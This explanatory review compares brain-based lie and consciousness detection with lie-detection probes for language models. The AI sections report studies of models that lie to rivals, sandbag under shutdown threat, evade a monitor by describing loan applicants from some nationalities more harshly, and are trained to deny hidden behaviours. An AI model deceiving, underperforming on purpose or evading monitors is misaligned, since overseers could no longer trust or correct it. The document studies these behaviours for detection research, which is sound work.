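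The anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, often appears in studies of deception, but it is not very selective. *Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience* describes it as sensitive to conflicting information and to gains and losses of reward. According to *When fixing problems kills personal development*, physical or mental effort also activates it, even without conflict. An honest person doing difficult arithmetic for money may experience the same mix of conflict, effort and reward that a liar might.

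A classifier that uses the whole brain can be more selective than any single region, but it learns to distinguish lying only from the kinds of honest responses in its training data. If those responses were all easy, as in Jiang and colleagues' true blocks, the classifier has no examples from which to learn to ignore effort.

### Two games with the same payoffs

Lee, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing deception from its confounds*, measured how much of a brain-based lie detector's success comes from something other than lying. They scanned 40 volunteers at Peking University and analysed 33, excluding seven who had made the same kind of choice in more than 90% of trials in at least one game.

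In both games, a volunteer saw two ways of dividing money with another player. One might give the volunteer $10 and the other player $7, and the other the reverse. The other player would choose between the options without seeing them, so the volunteer sent a message first. The games differed only in the messages:

- In the deception game, the message was a factual claim, such as "Option A will earn you more money than B". Recommending the option that was better for the volunteer required a lie.
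- In the control game, the message was a preference, such as "I prefer that you choose option A". Recommending the same option was selfish but not dishonest.

The researchers told volunteers that other players follow the message 78% of the time. Nobody told the volunteers to lie, which avoids Kanwisher's objection to most deception studies. They recommended the selfish option in 54.6% of trials when it required a lie and in 61.9% when it didn't, so having to lie deterred some of them.

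Lee and colleagues trained a classifier on the deception game, using the strength of activity across the brain rather than connectivity. They always tested it on a person left out of training. Then they applied the classifier to the control game to see whether it gave selfish choices higher "lie" scores than generous ones.

| | Deception game | Control game |
|---|---|---|
| Correct for one person's two averaged images | 78.8% (26 of 33 people) | 69.7% (23 of 33 people) |
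| AUROC for single choices | 0.566 | 0.554 |

The classifier did almost as well in a second game, where nobody could lie. Neither difference between the games was statistically significant, though 33 people are too few to prove that the scores are equal. In a more direct test, the classifier did no better than chance when it had to distinguish lies in the first game from selfish choices in the second.

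The 78.8% also makes the signal look much stronger than it is. The researchers averaged each person's lies into one image and their honest messages into another, and the classifier had to tell the two images apart. Averaging reduces noise, so if the noise in each trial is independent, an AUROC of 0.566 for single choices should produce about 77% accuracy after averaging about 20 lies and 20 honest messages. The two figures therefore probably reflect the same weak signal. An examiner couldn't do this averaging in practice, because it requires knowing in advance how to separate the lies from the honest answers.

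### Dual-goal tuning

Having found the confound, Lee and colleagues tried to remove it. Their method, dual-goal tuning, gives the classifier a second goal besides detecting lies, which is to perform at chance in the control game. They first trained the weights b as usual. They then measured how strongly each voxel varied with selfish choices in the control game, which gives a second list of numbers, C, and subtracted a multiple of C from the weights:

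new b = b − λ · (C · b / C · C) · C

With λ = 1, the new weights have no overlap with C. The researchers adjusted λ so that the classifier could no longer distinguish selfish choices from generous ones in people it wasn't trained on.

A toy example with two voxels shows how removing the selfishness signal can also weaken the lie signal. Suppose a selfish choice raises both voxels by 1, so C = (1, 1), while a lie raises the first by 2 and the second by 1. With weights b = (2, 1), a lie scores 5 points above an honest message, but a selfish choice also scores 3 points above a generous one. Since C · b = 3 and C · C = 2, the method subtracts 1.5 from each weight, leaving (0.5, −0.5). A selfish choice now adds nothing to the score, and a lie adds half a point. If both voxels have equal and independent noise, the lie's signal relative to the noise has fallen by about two thirds.

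In the real data, the loss on the original task was tiny. AUROC for single choices in the deception game went from 0.566 to 0.560, while the correlation between the classifier's score and selfishness in the control game went from 0.084 to −0.007. Three simpler methods did worse:

- Removing the voxels that predicted selfish choices also removed information about lying, because the two signals share voxels.
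- Adding the control choices to the training data, all labelled "truth", left the score correlated with selfishness.
- Subtracting the variation explained by behaviour in the control game lowered accuracy as well as the confound.

Only the tuned classifier distinguished lies from merely selfish choices. Its AUROC was 0.533 (P = 0.018), meaning a random lie scored higher than a random selfish choice about 53% of the time. This is evidence that the brain's response to lying is not just a response to selfishness, but the classifier separates the two far too weakly to serve as a lie detector.

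After the correction, the left occipital pole, a visual area, no longer predicted lies, so its earlier success had come from the confound. The superior frontal gyrus and part of the anterior cingulate still predicted lies.

Even that signal may not be specific to lying. Lee and colleagues suggest that some regions may respond to judging whether a message is true, which only the deception game requires. Lying may also take more self-control or more concern for one's reputation. Every lie in the game also benefited the liar. Ruling out each alternative would require another matched game, with another group of volunteers or more hours in the scanner.

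### A probe that can't tell truth from the prescribed answer

*The Truth Was Never Gone*, a September 2026 paper by Dylan Jayabahu, works out a similar problem for language models in a case simple enough to prove, the game in which an ally should get the true bit and a rival the opposite. The prompt states the bit, as in "The access flag is currently set to 1", and the model answers with one of two letters, whose meanings change from trial to trial. If K stands for 1 and L for 0, a matched pair of trials looks like this:

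| | An ally asks | A rival asks |
|---|---|---|
| True bit | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | 1 | 0 |
| Prescribed letter | K | L |

In conversations with an ally, the true bit always matches the prescribed answer, so a probe trained on these conversations to predict one gets exactly the same weights as a probe trained to predict the other. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. Holding out some ally conversations for testing doesn't help distinguish the two, because the labels agree there too.

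With a rival, the labels are always opposite. Say two rival trials have a true bit of 1 and get probe scores of 0.2 and 0.6, and three have a true bit of 0 and get scores of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. A trial with bit 1 outscores one with bit 0 in just one of the six possible pairs, so AUROC for truth is 1/6. For the prescribed answer, the positive and negative cases swap places, and the same scores win the other five pairs, for an AUROC of 5/6. If ties count as half, this holds for any set of scores:

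AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for truth

A probe may score near 0 for truth because it detects the prescribed answer, not because the model has learned to hide the truth. Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B until it answered falsely in every rival trial tested. At the final layer, the probe trained on allies had an AUROC for truth of 0.006, averaged over three training runs. The same probe scored 0.994 as a detector of the prescribed answer, and a new probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 for truth on the same activations.

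The second probe did more than reverse the first probe's sign, which would have ranked ally conversations backwards. But it had the advantage of using about 700 examples, compared with 350 for the first, including some from labelled rival conversations. The result shows that the true bit was still available in the activations, but not how much of the improvement came from separating the labels.

A probe trained on allies does not always track the prescribed answer either. Two other reward-trained models gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and their ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth.

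### Refitting or freezing the probe

Jayabahu also found that comparisons between prompts can mislead when each prompt gets its own probe. Llama-3.1-8B played a plain version of the game under 15 different instructions, one of them a reference, with its weights unchanged. A single ally probe, trained under the reference instruction and then frozen, had an AUROC for truth on rivals between 0.875 and 1.000 under all 14 other instructions. When Jayabahu trained a new ally probe for each of the 14, the AUROC ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, which misleadingly suggests that some prompts had reversed the model's representation of truth.

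The largest gap occurred under one instruction, where the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986 on the same rival trials. Both had classified every held-out ally trial correctly, so the usual check on new examples of the same kind did not reveal that they would disagree.

Frozen probes sometimes do worse than refitted ones. In another version of the game, the prompt didn't state the bit, and the model had to infer it by comparing the lengths of two queues. On a reward-trained Gemma, probes fitted on the original game and then frozen scored as low as 0.282 in this version, while refitted ones reached 1.000.

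The queue version also addresses the study's main limit, which is that the original prompt states the bit, so a probe may only find a copy that the model has carried forward. A probe could detect the stated bit by layer 4 but could not detect the bit that an instructed Gemma had inferred until after layer 16, which suggests that the probe was detecting the result of a computation. However, no model in the queue version lied to rivals reliably, so only the version with the stated bit showed constant lying together with a score near 0. All the results come from one simple game with one-letter answers, and Jayabahu does not claim that aliasing caused the failures that others have reported.

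The argument does apply to probes trained on paired instructions, where the label is the instruction and not the lie. With equally many examples of each, the two labels agree in this share of cases:

agreement = ½ × [(1 − lying rate when told to be honest) + lying rate when told to deceive]

A detector that picked up only the instruction to lie or tell the truth would correctly classify about 75% of the answers from Jiang and colleagues' volunteers, who gave false answers about 5% of the time in true blocks and 56% in lie blocks. For a model that obeys perfectly, it would classify 100% correctly, so the data can't separate lying from receiving the instruction to lie. Jayabahu also tested probes on inserted replies that couldn't be lies because they said nothing about the bit, and the probes still distinguished the two instructions.

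### Truth against likelihood, belief and obedience

A more direct way to find out what a probe tracks is to build cases where truth no longer coincides with the signals that usually accompany it. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, did this for probes from earlier research. They first had models play 15 characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even when it fitted the character. Others might dispute this definition.

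In the original recordings, every false answer followed a character's prompt and every true one followed an ordinary prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. The researchers then placed both answers after the same character's prompt. They also built three smaller tests:

- Likelihood: earlier examples in the conversation make the false answer the more probable one.
- Character's belief: the model plays someone who privately believes, for example, that 7 × 6 = 13.
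- Obedience: the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer, 13, comes in round brackets, and the false answer, 11, comes in square ones.

These are the AUROCs on Llama-3.3-70B for the standard probe trained on paired instructions, for Cooney and colleagues' probe, which reads the model's reply to "Did you lie?", and for a new probe:

| Test | Paired instructions | "Did you lie?" | New probe |
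|---|---|---|---|
| Character and ordinary prompts | 0.862 | 0.901 | 0.980 |
| Same character's prompt for both answers | 0.438 | 0.328 | 0.976 |
| Likelihood | 0.399 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Character's belief | 0.747 | 0.993 | 1.000 |
| Obedience | 0.170 | 0.141 | 1.000 |

All three would look good if judged only by the first row. Obedience was the worst problem, which makes sense because developers train models both to be honest and to follow instructions, so a true answer is nearly always also an obedient one. The only earlier probe to score above chance on obedience had ranked answers backwards on other tests.

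The new probe is an ordinary logistic regression with different training data. The researchers trained it on simple true and false statements, and on questions where the model was instructed to answer wrongly. They inserted both the true and the false answer to each question and labelled them by their truth, so the true answer violated the instruction and was unlikely. The probe's perfect scores on the three small tests were expected, because von Klinski and colleagues designed its training data around the distinctions those tests measure. Its score of 0.976 under the characters' prompts is better evidence, since it had never trained on such characters.

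Passing a list of tests doesn't rule out confounds that nobody has listed. On Gemma 4, Cooney and colleagues' probe was almost perfect on all three small tests, yet scored 0.171 when both answers followed the same character's prompt. Something those tests didn't cover must have caused the low score.

Yes-or-no questions create a similar ambiguity because a false answer is always the opposite of the true one. A probe can find the truth by detecting what the model is about to say and reversing it. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026), a probe that scored 0.985 on a two-way task dropped to chance on questions with more options, where knowing the wrong answer doesn't reveal the right one. A different method, based on contrasts between the options, still worked on those questions.

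*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) separated whether an answer is correct from whether the model judges it correct. The two differ when the model endorses a wrong answer or rejects a right one. Probes trained to detect correct answers often ranked the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected right ones. In four models with up to 14 billion parameters, the direction associated with the model's own judgement transferred between mathematics and factual questions, while the direction associated with correctness did not.

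A detector that follows the model's beliefs when they differ from the facts is a poor fact-checker, but it may still be a useful lie detector, because lying depends on what the model believes. Validating a detector only on questions where belief and fact agree won't show which of the two it tracks.

### Models trained to answer "did you lie?"

Detectors other than probes can also learn the wrong thing. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, August 2026) reports an Anthropic study of models trained to detect their own lies. The researchers changed the weights of Gemma 3 models, rather than fitting a classifier to their activations, so that the models would answer A for yes or B for no after a transcript ending in a question such as "Did you lie?"

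The researchers collected about 200,000 examples from eight families of models, in 12 settings. In one, a chess program is told that it will be shut down if it plays too well, and it picks a bad move. In another, a model learns from examples that a star marks the right answer, then picks a starred wrong answer and invents a reason that doesn't mention the star. The researchers trained on half the kinds of lie, with about 5,000 examples at a time, and tested on the other half.

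AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data, but was 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds, barely better than asking the untrained model. Neither longer training nor combining more datasets closed the gap. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, which suggests that the models quickly learned something easy to recognise in each setting.

Detectors transferred better between lies that were similar on the surface. A detector trained on false denials of ability in ASCII art tasks also did well at detecting deliberately bad chess, where the lie again involved pretending to be less able. Training on factual lies didn't help with role-play, and lies about ability were nearly impossible to detect after training on other kinds of lies.

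Hopkins and colleagues give three possible reasons. A model may have no access to the cause of its own answer, so it can't learn to report that a star influenced it. Some of the "lies" may be reflexes, such as agreeing with whatever the user says. Role-play may temporarily change what the model believes, in which case some labels are wrong. In any of these cases, the detector could learn only the surface features of a setting.

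The first reason may not apply to probes, which don't depend on the model's ability to report anything. For the probes that Hollinsworth and colleagues trained, more data did improve detection on new tasks. The researchers had about 30 times as many training examples as the Anthropic study, and they arranged most of them to remove an easy shortcut. After an honest or a false answer, the user asks something like "Did you answer accurately?", and the researchers insert either reply:

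| | Reply is "Yes" | Reply is "No" |
|---|---|---|
| First answer was honest | Honest | Lie |
| First answer was a lie | Lie | Honest |

Because the four combinations are equally common, neither the word "Yes" nor the presence of an earlier lie predicts the label on its own, so a probe has to use how the reply relates to the answer before it. The two studies differ in too many ways to show that this design explains the better transfer, but the design removes a shortcut that more examples alone would not remove.

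### Misleading truths and the words of a denial

A detector that responds only to false statements could still miss much deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, describes the American court case of Bronston, who was asked whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that his company had had one in Zurich for about six months. This was true, but it led the questioner to believe, wrongly, that he had never had a personal account.

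Berger wrote an honest answer, a false answer and a misleading but true answer to each of 97 questions. For example, the misleading answer to a question about what a hippopotamus eats is that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey. When prompted to deceive without lying and given two examples, Gemma-2-9B chose the misleading answer 74 times and Llama-3.1-8B 67 times. Mistral-7B couldn't do this reliably.

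Berger then trained truth probes on about 6,200 other statements, either alone or as replies to a question, and counted how often they flagged each kind of answer:

| Model and training data | Lies | Misleading truths | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, single statements | 84% | 54% | 23% |
| Llama, dialogues | 84% | 74% | 7% |
| Gemma, single statements | 84% | 47% | 18% |
| Gemma, dialogues | 80% | 64% | 5% |

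Training the probes on dialogues helped them detect misleading truths and reduced false alarms. Berger suggests that the probes may have detected deceptiveness as well as falsehood. But many of the misleading replies don't answer the question, and the probes may have detected that irrelevance. Testing them on irrelevant but harmless replies would separate the two explanations. Berger also proposes probing a model's representation of what the listener believes, which would come closer to measuring deception itself.

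A direction meant to detect lying can respond more to an answer's wording than to whether the answer is honest. Al Zami and colleagues built one of their role-play directions from characters who deny knowledge they have and characters who speak honestly about what they know. On questions about hazardous knowledge, it flagged 88% of false denials and 95% of honest denials, but no honest answers that claimed knowledge. It was detecting answers that amounted to "I don't know", whether or not they were true.

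Another of their directions was built without deceptive characters, from the difference between sycophants, who tell people what they want to hear, and characters who don't. With the hazardous-knowledge questions excluded, it transferred better on Llama than the other detectors they compared, scoring 0.936 against 0.917 for their main role-play direction. It may represent something that flattery and lying share, such as a willingness to say what suits the moment. But if a direction built without liars can detect lies better than the others, then detecting lies well is poor evidence that a direction represents lying.

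A false denial requires the model to both know the answer and deny it, and their knowledge direction covers only the knowing. Adding the two kinds of direction can't fully capture the combination, since the sum can be high when only one part is.

### Matched controls and dual-goal tuning for probes

Matched controls are much easier to build for language models than for people. Lee and colleagues had to drop seven volunteers who rarely varied their choices, and they couldn't make volunteers tell lies that lost them money. With a model, a researcher can insert a true and a false answer after the same prompt.

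The drawback of inserted answers is that the model hasn't chosen to lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues avoided this in one test by using questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten. They added a hint towards another answer and sampled replies until the same prompt had produced both the model's usual answer and the hinted one. This gave between 197 and 601 pairs per model. Dishonesty is still confounded with agreeing with the hint, because the dishonest answer in each pair is always the hinted one.

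The same researchers tested for hidden goals by comparing identical denials from two models, only one of which had the goal. Both models were asked the same question, but a probe could succeed just by identifying the model. They therefore also compared false and honest denials within one model, which removes that shortcut but means the denials concern different goals. Success on both comparisons rules out more alternative explanations than success on only one. The first comparison couldn't be done with people, because they can't be given a secret goal by retraining.

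Deciding which controls to build remains difficult. Obedience became an obvious confound only after someone tested for it. Matched honest cases are also hard to make for lies that a model tells on its own initiative, because removing the reason to lie may change the activations in many other ways.

Nobody appears to have published the full equivalent of dual-goal tuning for a deception probe. Von Klinski and colleagues changed the training data instead, which Lee and colleagues couldn't do as freely. Moustafa and colleagues tested two related methods. The first, from Bürger and colleagues, uses separate directions for truth and negation. The second, from Boxo and colleagues, repeatedly removes a probe's direction, but it removes deception, whereas dual-goal tuning would remove the confound.

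In the closest attempt, Al Zami and colleagues measured a wording direction, the difference between inserted denials and inserted claims of knowledge, and removed it from their knowledge direction, much as Lee and colleagues removed selfishness. On Llama, AUROC for the whole hazardous-knowledge dataset fell from 0.865 to 0.349, so the original score had depended on the wording. On replies that were identical word for word, AUROC barely changed, from 0.793 to 0.792. Lee and colleagues had adjusted their removal until the detector performed at chance on a separate control task, but Al Zami and colleagues did not.

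A researcher could do that with quizzes in which the user openly asks for wrong answers, a control missing from Niyigaba and colleagues' sandbagging study. They would measure how each activation differs between requested wrong answers and ordinary right ones, then subtract that pattern from the probe's weights until the probe could no longer tell the two kinds of answer apart in new quizzes. The decisive test would be whether the probe still scored real lies above requested wrong answers.

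If a model represents lying mainly as saying something it knows to be wrong, subtracting that signal would remove most of what makes the probe useful. A company monitoring its own model might then prefer the uncorrected probe and accept false alarms on quizzes, which a person can dismiss by reading the prompt. Someone who wants to use the probe's score as evidence that a model intended to deceive would need the corrected probe.

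## Labels without ground truth: consciousness and machine belief

Matched controls and dual-goal tuning work only if the researcher knows which answers are lies. Neuroscientists have an even harder labelling problem with people who survive a severe brain injury but can't communicate, because nobody knows for certain which of them are conscious.

Doctors diagnose these patients at the bedside. Patients in a vegetative state, also called unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, open their eyes but show only reflexes. Minimally conscious patients show some sign of awareness, such as following a moving object with their eyes. Engemann, Raimondo and colleagues (2018), in *Robust EEG-based cross-site and cross-protocol classification of states of consciousness*, cite evidence that more than 40% of diagnoses can be wrong when doctors rely on their own judgement. If doctors repeat a standard 23-point scale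 three to five times, the expected error rate is 6–17%.

### Error or discovery

Researchers train classifiers on these diagnoses, but hospitals need the classifiers for patients whose diagnosis may be wrong. Sitt, King and colleagues (2014) point out in *Large scale screening of neural signatures of consciousness in patients* that when a classifier and a doctor disagree, the classifier may be wrong or may have detected something the doctor couldn't see.

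Suppose a classifier flags as conscious 76% of conscious patients and 33% of unconscious ones, and doctors have labelled 100 patients unresponsive. If 15 of them are conscious, the classifier flags about 11 of those and 28 of the other 85, so about 29% of the patients it flags are conscious. If 40 are conscious, the share is 61%. Researchers therefore need to know how often doctors are wrong to interpret a disagreement between the classifier and the doctors, but that is one of the things they hoped to learn from the classifier.

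### Information sharing between electrodes

King, Sitt and colleagues (2013), in *Information sharing in the brain indexes consciousness in noncommunicative patients*, introduced an EEG measure of connectivity designed to resist volume conduction. It takes three values of a signal, a fixed interval apart, and keeps only their order, so 2, 5, 3 becomes "lowest, highest, middle". There are six possible orders. The measure then compares how often order x in one signal coincides with order y in the other, p(x, y), with how often it would if the signals were independent:

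information sharing = Σ w(x, y) · p(x, y) · log[ p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y)) ] / log 6

The weight w is 1 unless the two orders are identical or exact opposites. In those cases it is 0, because a single source that reaches both electrodes could produce either pattern. King and colleagues found that information sharing increased from vegetative to minimally conscious to conscious patients, regardless of what caused the injury or how long ago it happened.

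Sitt and colleagues compared 92 measures, including this one. They used 181 recordings of people listening to series of tones for half an hour, 167 from 113 brain-injured patients and the rest from healthy people. King and colleagues also had 181 recordings, with the same number in each diagnosis, so the two studies almost certainly share their data and don't confirm each other independently.

Of the individual measures, information sharing in the theta band best separated vegetative from minimally conscious patients, with an AUROC of 0.74. When the researchers chose the best measure within each training set, which avoids circular analysis, the AUROC was 0.71. A classifier that combined all the measures reached 0.78. Minimally conscious patients were also slightly more awake, so the researchers repeated the comparison of individual measures among patients who opened their eyes only when stimulated.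 The results hardly changed, which makes it less likely that the measures were just detecting wakefulness.

The combined classifier disagreed with the doctors about 25 of the 75 recordings from patients labelled vegetative. To find out whether any of these were discoveries, Sitt and colleagues checked which patients showed signs of consciousness in the next six weeks:

| Recordings labelled vegetative | Later signs of consciousness | No signs | Unknown |
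|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier agreed | 11 | 39 | 0 |
| Classifier said minimally conscious | 11 | 12 | 2 |

Where the outcome is known, patients recovered after 48% of the disputed recordings and 22% of the others (P = 0.025). The bedside scores didn't predict recovery, so the classifier had detected something the examination missed. That may not have been consciousness, because a patient with a less damaged brain could have a healthier EEG and a better chance of recovery while still unconscious.

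### New patients and a second hospital

Engemann and colleagues tested whether such a classifier works on other groups of patients. They used 327 recordings from 268 patients in Paris and Liège, and combined 28 EEG measures using 2,000 decision trees. The classifier had an AUROC of 0.73 when trained on one group of Paris patients and tested on a later Paris group. It reached 0.78 in Liège when trained on both Paris groups, although the Paris patients had been listening to tones and the Liège patients had been resting.

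Information sharing on its own didn't transfer as well. It had scored 0.75 in the first Paris group, but on new patients it was not meaningfully better than a dummy classifier. Of the three single measures tested on each new group, only the strength of alpha waves clearly beat the dummy classifier, and it isn't a measure of connectivity.

Wrong labels put a ceiling on these scores. Suppose 17% of the patients labelled unresponsive are conscious and every other label is right. A perfect detector would always rank a minimally conscious patient above a truly unconscious one, but would do no better than chance against the mislabelled 17%:

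AUROC = 0.83 × 1 + 0.17 × 0.5 = 0.915

Even if a quarter of the patients were mislabelled, the highest possible score would be 0.875, so wrong labels of this kind probably explain only part of the gap between 0.78 and 1.

Engemann and colleagues also flipped some of the training labels at random, and performance in Liège stayed stable with up to 20% of them wrong. This is limited evidence that a classifier can tolerate doctors' errors, because those errors aren't random. Doctors are more likely to mislabel a conscious patient who is paralysed, deaf or unable to understand speech. If those disabilities also affect the EEG, a classifier can learn to detect the ability to respond rather than consciousness, and it will then make the same mistakes about these patients as the doctors.

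Two of the Liège patients had such a label from an fMRI test, which had shown signs of conscious processing although they seemed unresponsive at the bedside. The classifier classified both as minimally conscious. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a classifier that flags a third of unresponsive patients, as Sitt and colleagues' did, would flag both by chance one time in nine.

### Connectivity patterns that come and go

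In most fMRI studies, each edge summarises a whole scan. In *Human consciousness is supported by dynamic complex patterns of brain signal coordination*, Demertzi, Tagliazucchi and colleagues (2019) instead measured how closely each pair of 42 brain regions was synchronised at each moment, which gave 861 edges at a time. They scanned 159 people at four sites and clustered the moments from 125 of them into four recurring patterns.

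In one pattern, activity in distant brain regions was strongly coordinated, with some regions rising together and others moving in opposite directions. This pattern was most common in healthy people, less common in minimally conscious patients and rarest in unresponsive ones. In another, coordination was low everywhere and mostly followed the brain's physical wiring. Unresponsive patients spent the most time in this second pattern. Similar patterns appeared when the researchers analysed each site separately or changed the number of clusters.

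They then looked for the same patterns in two groups whose data they hadn't used to define them. Eleven patients in Ontario all seemed unresponsive, but some could follow commands in the scanner by imagining an activity. Those patients spent less time in the low-coordination pattern than the others. Among 23 patients in Liège under the anaesthetic propofol, that pattern was the most common, whatever their diagnosis.

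Both checks have the same weakness, according to *A systematic investigation of the association between network dynamics in the human brain and the state of consciousness* (2020). Anaesthesia removes the ability to respond along with consciousness. The patients who followed commands must also have retained considerable mental abilities, since imagining an activity on request is demanding even for healthy people. The patterns might therefore reflect those abilities rather than consciousness, just as a lie classifier might reflect effort rather than dishonesty.

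A simpler measure, the number of switches between patterns, did not distinguish awake people from unconscious ones. In *Dynamic Patterns of Global Brain Communication Differentiate Conscious From Unconscious Patients* (2021), awake people switched between 0 and 13 times, which covered the whole range found in the unconscious groups.

### Calibrating on people who can report

One way round the missing labels is to develop a measure on people who can say whether they were conscious, then apply it to people who can't. The perturbational complexity index, which Casali and colleagues introduced in 2013, does this by stimulating the brain and measuring how complex the response is. *Evaluating the Effect of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation on Disorders of Consciousness* describes the steps:

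1. Apply a magnetic pulse to the head and record the EEG for 300 milliseconds.
2. Estimate which parts of the cortex responded at each moment, and write the result as a table of ones and zeros.
3. Compress the table, much as a computer compresses a file. The less it can be compressed, the higher the index.

A response compresses well if it stays in one place or is the same everywhere, so a high index requires a response that spreads widely and differs from place to place. In Casali and colleagues' data, the index ranged from 0.44 to 0.67 in 32 healthy, awake people, from 0.18 to 0.28 in non-REM sleep, and from 0.12 to 0.31 under three different anaesthetics. Vegetative patients scored 0.19 to 0.31 and minimally conscious patients 0.32 to 0.49.

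*Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity* (Casarotto et al., 2016) tested the idea on a larger scale. Its benchmark group consisted of 150 people, either healthy or brain-injured but able to communicate, who could all report whether they had been conscious. A single cutoff on the index perfectly separated the conscious recordings from the unconscious ones. Because the researchers chose the cutoff using those same recordings, the minimally conscious patients are a better test, and 94.7% of them scored above the cutoff.

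Nine of the 43 vegetative patients also had high values, in the range of conscious people. Casarotto and colleagues suggest that these nine may have a capacity for consciousness that doesn't show in their behaviour. Their argument is stronger than one based on a classifier trained on bedside diagnoses, because no doctor's judgement went into the cutoff. But it assumes that the index means the same thing in a severely damaged brain as in a sleeping one, which the vegetative patients can't confirm.

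In *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG* (2026), an international expert group still regards the index as reliable. The group adds that the index's sensitivity doesn't depend on the pattern of the background EEG, which Sitt's and Engemann's classifiers mostly relied on.

### Following commands without moving

Researchers can also get around the problem by finding independent evidence about the patients. A doctor can ask an unresponsive patient to imagine playing tennis and check whether activity in the relevant brain regions rises and falls with the instructions. *From detection to decision* (2026) describes how Monti and colleagues used two kinds of imagery to mean "yes" and "no", which allowed simple communication.

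Bodien and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, tested 353 patients at six centres using fMRI, EEG or both. Of the 241 who showed no visible response to commands, 60 (25%) followed them in these tests. But of the 112 who did respond visibly, only 43 (38%) did so in the tests. A patient who passes is almost certainly aware. Failing is very weak evidence that a patient is unaware, because the task requires being alert, understanding speech and concentrating for minutes at a time.

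Command-following therefore gives researchers some reliable examples of consciousness but none of its absence. With these examples, they can estimate how many conscious patients a classifier detects, but not how many unconscious patients it wrongly labels conscious. Even the first estimate may be too high, since patients who can do the task are probably among the least impaired. For the perturbational index, researchers have reliable examples of both states, but these come from people unlike the patients who need the test.

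### When a false statement is a lie

Labels for language models have a similar weakness, because whether a statement is a lie depends on what the model believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the main obstacle to progress is a shortage of examples that anyone can confidently label. They focus on strategic deception, meaning systematically trying to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something, and describe three ambiguities.

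One model learned to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which decided whether to approve them. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the other countries more critically. It might be deliberately evading the monitor, or it might just have a habit of using harsher words for some nationalities, much as an opossum plays dead by reflex. Researchers can test this by changing what the model has reason to believe, for example by telling it that nobody checks the summaries, and seeing whether it changes how it describes applicants.

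A model's false answer may be role-play rather than deceit, just as an author who writes a liar's dialogue isn't deceiving the reader. In one test from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the president. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that everything was secure, but added stage directions about its posture and expression, as if writing fiction. When researchers asked Gemini who had probably written such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

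The researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model. Gemini then claimed to be Qwen and was very hard to persuade otherwise. Telling it to "pretend you are Qwen" didn't have this effect, which suggests that the plain statement had changed what Gemini believed about itself. If so, Gemini was honestly mistaken rather than concealing its belief. Hopkins and colleagues suspected that something similar had happened in the role-play examples in Anthropic's study.

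Smith and colleagues attribute a belief to a system if doing so helps predict its behaviour. This works fairly well for animals because we can usually guess what they want. A dog that wants food and goes to the kitchen probably believes there is food there. Researchers are often unsure of both a language model's goals and its beliefs, and changing the prompt can alter either.

They consider five workarounds and find all of them useful but none sufficient:

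- **Detect known falsehoods instead of deception.** These are easier to produce, and Liars' Bench takes this approach, but the researcher still has to know what the model believes.
- **Use the model's written reasoning for labels.** When a model writes that it intends to deceive, the label is usually clear. But this method labels any deception that the model doesn't write down as honest, so researchers can't tell whether a detector would catch it.
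- **Train a known belief into the model.** Training sometimes fails to do this, especially if the belief is implausible, so researchers have to check the result just as they would for any other model.
- **Study deception in realistic tasks.** Actions give better evidence of belief than words do, but realistic settings also allow more explanations for the same behaviour.
- **Hope that detectors trained on simple lies will generalise.** They might, but confirming it would require the reliable examples of strategic deception that researchers lack.

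The second workaround may not last, since newer models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 depend less on written reasoning.

### Thirteen models with checked beliefs

Cooney and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, tried to build model organisms whose beliefs they could check. They count a false statement as a lie only if the model knows in that same conversation that the statement is false. Liars' Bench is less strict and accepts evidence of the belief from other contexts.

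They first surveyed seven families of publicly available organisms and found little evidence that most of them were lying. Some developers had checked only the behaviour of their organisms, including the developers of "password-locked" models, which perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. The developers of one such set wrote that their models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging". Other organisms hint at a secret word without ever saying it, but they might have learned which hints to give without representing the word.

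The best evidence came from models trained to treat the user as a man or a woman while denying that they know the user's gender. Cooney and colleagues tested these models on new tasks in which gender matters but nobody asks about it. For example, "I went" in French is "je suis allé" for a man and "je suis allée" for a woman. An earlier model that was meant to treat the user as a woman assumed a man 23% of the time. The Liars' Bench model that was meant to treat the user as a man did so only 49% of the time, though a model can often answer such questions without using gender at all.

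Another problem was that developers built many of these organisms on Llama-3.3-70B, whose descriptions of itself are unreliable. Without any special training, it gave false confessions in 17.5% to 20% of its answers to questions about four hidden traits, compared with at most 2.5% for two newer Qwen models. Some prompted lies also had doubtful labels. In a Liars' Bench dataset of multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects, a checking model disputed the supposedly correct answer in 34% of the examples labelled as lies, so some of those answers may have been true.

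The researchers built their own organisms in five steps:

1. Write a prompt that describes a hidden behaviour and tells the model to think about it openly in its reasoning but deny it in its answers.
2. Generate about 2,000 questions, some that should trigger the behaviour and some that shouldn't.
3. Collect the model's reasoning and answers.
4. Have another model make small corrections.
5. Remove the prompt and train the model on the corrected examples.

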